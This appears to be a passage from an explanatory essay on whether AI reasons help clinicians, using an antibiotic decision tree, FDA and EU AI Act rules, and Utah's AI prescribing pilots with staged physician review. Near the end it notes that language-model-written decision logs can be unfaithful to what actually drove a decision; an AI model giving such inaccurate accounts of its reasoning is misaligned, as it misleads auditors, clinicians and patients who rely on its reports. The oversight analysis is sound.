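A prescriber can check a rationale carefully and still give the wrong drug, because a faithful rationale covers only the information the system used. Suppose the antibiotic tree recommends fosfomycin for the 67-year-old woman with a bladder infection. Whether the drug works depends partly on her bacteria, which nobody has tested yet. Many women in the Spanish trial had not recovered a week after taking it, and a woman who recovers can have the same decision path as one who doesn't.

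A path also doesn't show which questions are missing from the tree. A healthy woman in the last days of pregnancy would get nitrofurantoin after one question about her kidneys, although doctors avoid the drug at that stage because it can damage the baby's red blood cells. A system trained on patient records can fail in the same way for any kind of patient who was rare in those records, and confounding can make its advice wrong even for common kinds of patients.

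### An allergy that nobody recorded

Now change one fact about the 67-year-old woman. She had a severe reaction to penicillin 30 years ago in another country, and nobody asked about allergies when she joined her present clinic. The tree runs on her record:

| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is her eGFR 45 ml/minute or more? | No, it is 38 | Last week's blood test |
| Has she taken trimethoprim in the past 3 months? | Yes | Her prescription history |
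| Does her record list a penicillin allergy? | No | An empty field |

A decision tree recommends pivmecillinam for a woman. Her doctor checks each answer in the tree against her record, finds no mistake and prescribes the drug. Within an hour of taking the first tablet, she is struggling to breathe.

Every step in the path was true of her record, which lists no allergy. The path was also faithful, because the tree would have switched to fosfomycin if someone had added the allergy. A researcher who scored guideline adherence from the same record would have marked the recommendation correct.

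The mistake was to treat "no allergy listed" as "no allergy". Suppose 100 of 1,000 women are allergic to penicillin and their records list 80 of those allergies. Of the 920 women with no listed allergy, 20 are allergic, or one in 46, but the answer to the third question is the same for all 920.

Developers can reduce the danger by allowing "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". If the field is empty, the software should stop until someone asks the patient, and a "no" should be recorded with the date and the name of the person who asked. These safeguards wouldn't help if a busy clerk had ticked "no known allergies" to get to the next screen.

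### Minutes to decide

Clinicians often cannot ask the patient in emergency and intensive care. The same woman might arrive confused and in septic shock, for which guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour.

Checking the system's reasons also takes time. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) divides the work into three steps. A doctor first has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, which is quick. The two slower steps are checking that the AI interpreted the sources correctly, and checking that its conclusion follows from them and suits this patient.

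Suppose a rationale makes eight factual claims and each takes 30 seconds to check. A doctor with two minutes can check four of them, so if one claim is false, she has an even chance of finding it. She will notice that the rationale leaves out a relevant fact only if she already knows that fact. Higher stakes may not make people more careful. Ashoo summarizes an experiment with simulated patients in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an old model, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

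A confidence score is quicker to read than a rationale, but Decision2Care's four undeferred errors all came with high confidence. Other ways to protect the patient depend on how soon a mistake shows. A vasopressor acts within minutes, so a doctor can start with a low dose and watch the blood pressure, which tests the advice more directly than reading the reasons would. It may take a day or more to see that an antibiotic isn't working, and stopping a drug doesn't undo an allergic reaction to it. For those decisions, the hospital has to do most of the checking before the emergency, by testing the software and setting its limits.

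### Validation against explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that existing explanation methods can't reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision. They recommended relying instead on validation, meaning thorough tests of how well the system performs, including at hospitals that played no part in its development. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults.

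They mainly criticized post-hoc explanations of black boxes, such as a heat map that colors the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. The map may highlight part of a lung without showing what about that area mattered, and a doctor may assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. With a decision path, she doesn't have to guess what mattered. But part of the argument applies to decision paths too, since a faithful path did not protect the woman with the unrecorded allergy.

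Doctors already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. Scientists still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but trials show that it does. A regulator that required a full explanation before approval would have kept a useful drug from patients.

The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. A paracetamol tablet stays the same from year to year, but a developer can change a model overnight. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, therefore calls for continuous monitoring, especially after updates, as well as clinical studies beforehand. Doctors also use their knowledge of how drugs work to protect people whom trials left out. Penicillin trials, for example, normally exclude people who are allergic to penicillin, so the results don't cover them. Doctors withhold pivmecillinam from these patients because they know it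 is a penicillin.

Defenders of explanation reply that validation measures average performance, while a clinician has to judge one patient. Suppose a system chose a suitable drug for 950 of 1,000 test patients. It could have done so for 942 of the 980 patients without a kidney transplant but only eight of the 20 with one. Reporting results for the transplant patients separately would help, but with so few of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. There might be no data on transplant patients who are also allergic to penicillin. A doctor treating one of them needs reasons she can check against that patient's case.

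Reasons also help people contest a decision. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give an invented example about referring patients with chest pain, not prescribing. A clinic gives one point for an abnormal heart tracing, one for raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts one if there is clearly another cause. Patients with at least two points get a cardiology review the same day. One patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. A high troponin result then raises the score to 2.5, enough for a same-day review. Anyone who disputes the decision can work out which facts would reverse it. The clinic later tries a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that it "depends on the overall picture".

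The score is easier to contest, but it can still be wrong. It has the same flaw as the antibiotic tree. The nurse enters 0 until the troponin result arrives, so the score treats a pending test as a normal result and the patient doesn't qualify for the review.

Ghassemi and colleagues have the better argument about whether a hospital should use a system at all, because even excellent explanations don't show how often patients treated with it are harmed. The defenders of explanation have their strongest argument when a validated system is used on a patient unlike those in its tests. Even then, an explanation helps only if the doctor can check it and does, and the overreliance experiments suggest that doctors will often miss the system's mistake.

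### Reasons as arguments to check

Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat a language model's reasons as arguments to weigh, and suggest that the model could present those arguments without making the decision. In diagnosis, for example, it would give the evidence for and against each possible condition, and the doctor would choose. Several models could also argue for different options.

This might have helped the woman with the empty allergy field, because the case against pivmecillinam would include the fact that it is a penicillin, which might prompt the doctor to ask whether she had ever reacted to one. The tree's path also mentions penicillin allergy, but presents the question as already answered.

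Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for this but did not test it. Arguments for and against four antibiotics take longer to read than one recommendation, so the format is poorly suited to emergencies. The model still selects the arguments, and the doctor may not notice if it omits the main objection to a drug.

### What American and European law require

Under US law, decision support software may avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review its reasoning. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces this rule to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. According to *A new era for clinical decision support software*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so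 that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they treat a patient. Software that doesn't meet this condition can still reach the market, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the agency may decide that software for time-critical decisions doesn't allow independent review, but it hasn't defined "time-critical". An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. In emergencies, the FDA therefore relies less on reasons a clinician could read and more on its own oversight of the product, a position close to that of Ghassemi and colleagues.

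*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Ashoo cites newer evidence for the concern. In a 2026 randomized trial, physicians who saw error-prone AI advice were 76% accurate, compared with 90% for a control group, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI training.

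The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is used in a medical device that an outside body must assess. Software that recommends drugs usually counts as such a device. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Neither article requires a written reason for each recommendation.

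Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient usually couldn't use Article 86 to find out why software recommended her antibiotic.

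The high-risk duties did not yet bind medical devices in December 2026. The 2024 text set a start date of August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. For the uses in the annex, the Commission proposed moving the date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A simpler duty in Article 50, to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, has applied since August 2, 2026.

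### Utah's prescribing pilots

The American exemption covers software that advises health professionals, so it doesn't fit an AI that deals directly with patients and sends prescriptions to a pharmacy. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal law technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

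Utah's first prescribing pilot is with the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI can only renew existing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her medicine's label, and the software looks up her latest prescription. The AI then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and allergies. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

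Unlike the antibiotic tree, this process includes asking the patient about allergies, so it could catch one missing from her record. The original list of 192 drugs included blood thinners, antidepressants and treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure, but none of the four antibiotics in the tree. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has since removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

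Other pilots cover psychiatric drugs and acne. In each one, human review becomes lighter as the AI meets its targets:

| Pilot | Drugs | First stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | A physician approves every renewal | Physicians review all renewals afterward, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines | A physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterward, then a monthly sample |
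| Nolla Health | First prescriptions of acne creams and gels, such as tretinoin | Two physicians approve every prescription | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, then at least 10% a month |

August AI, another renewal pilot, also starts with a physician reviewing every refill. No pilot includes controlled substances.

The targets mostly measure agreement with physicians. For Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. This is a sensible start, but a problem that affects one patient in 500 would be absent from 250 patients about 61% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal missing information that neither the AI nor the physician has. If both worked from a record that omitted an allergy, they could agree on a dangerous drug, and the case would count as a success.

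Under its original terms, Doctronic moved to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions, and the state must still approve the move. In a group of 40 drugs, 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug.

Physicians and the state disagree about whether prescription renewals are routine enough to automate. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which will no longer be the case in the pilot's later stages.

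About three months after the launch, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its AI's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctronic also promised to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, which it describes as full traceability of the AI's clinical reasoning. The promise doesn't specify what a log entry must contain or require a test of whether the logged reasons determined the decision. If a language model writes any of the log text, that text could be unfaithful in the ways that hint tests and edited cases have revealed in other models. In Nolla's pilot, outside auditors are to review decision logs and stress-test the system's limits.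 The stress tests could give better evidence than the logs alone.

### When no clinician reads the reasons first

Once a pilot reaches its later stages, a prescription can go to the pharmacy before a physician sees it. The pharmacist is then the last professional who can stop it. Doctronic must mark its renewals as AI-generated and give pharmacists a direct line to its physicians, but neither measure gives the pharmacist the AI's reasons.

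When a model makes high-stakes treatment decisions fully autonomously, its rationale can't be treated as an argument, because nobody is there to reject it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that explanations are not enough in such cases without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability. The explanations are useful only afterward, in audits, complaints and investigations of harm, where faithfulness matters most.

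An investigator would learn most from a record that lets her rerun the case. It would contain the patient's answers, any blank fields, the model version and the result of each automatic check. If a patient had an allergic reaction, the investigator could rerun the case with the allergy added and see whether the system rejected the drug. If it did, the fault probably lay in the interview or the patient's record. Otherwise, it probably lay in the software.

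Audits can find repeated mistakes, but often late. Suppose the same error affects ten prescriptions in a month, and all ten go to the pharmacy before the audit. Reviewers who read a random 10% of that month's prescriptions would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and those who read 5% would have about a 40% chance.

An investigation also has to establish who is responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for those physicians are unchanged. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division won't enforce certain conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the physician has no direct contact with the patient, though patients can still sue.

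A patient might want the reasons most of all, especially if the AI refuses her renewal or the drug harms her. Before the interview, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and how to complain. The required disclosures don't include the reasons for the AI's decision. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on providing patients with their medical records, although privacy law still applies.
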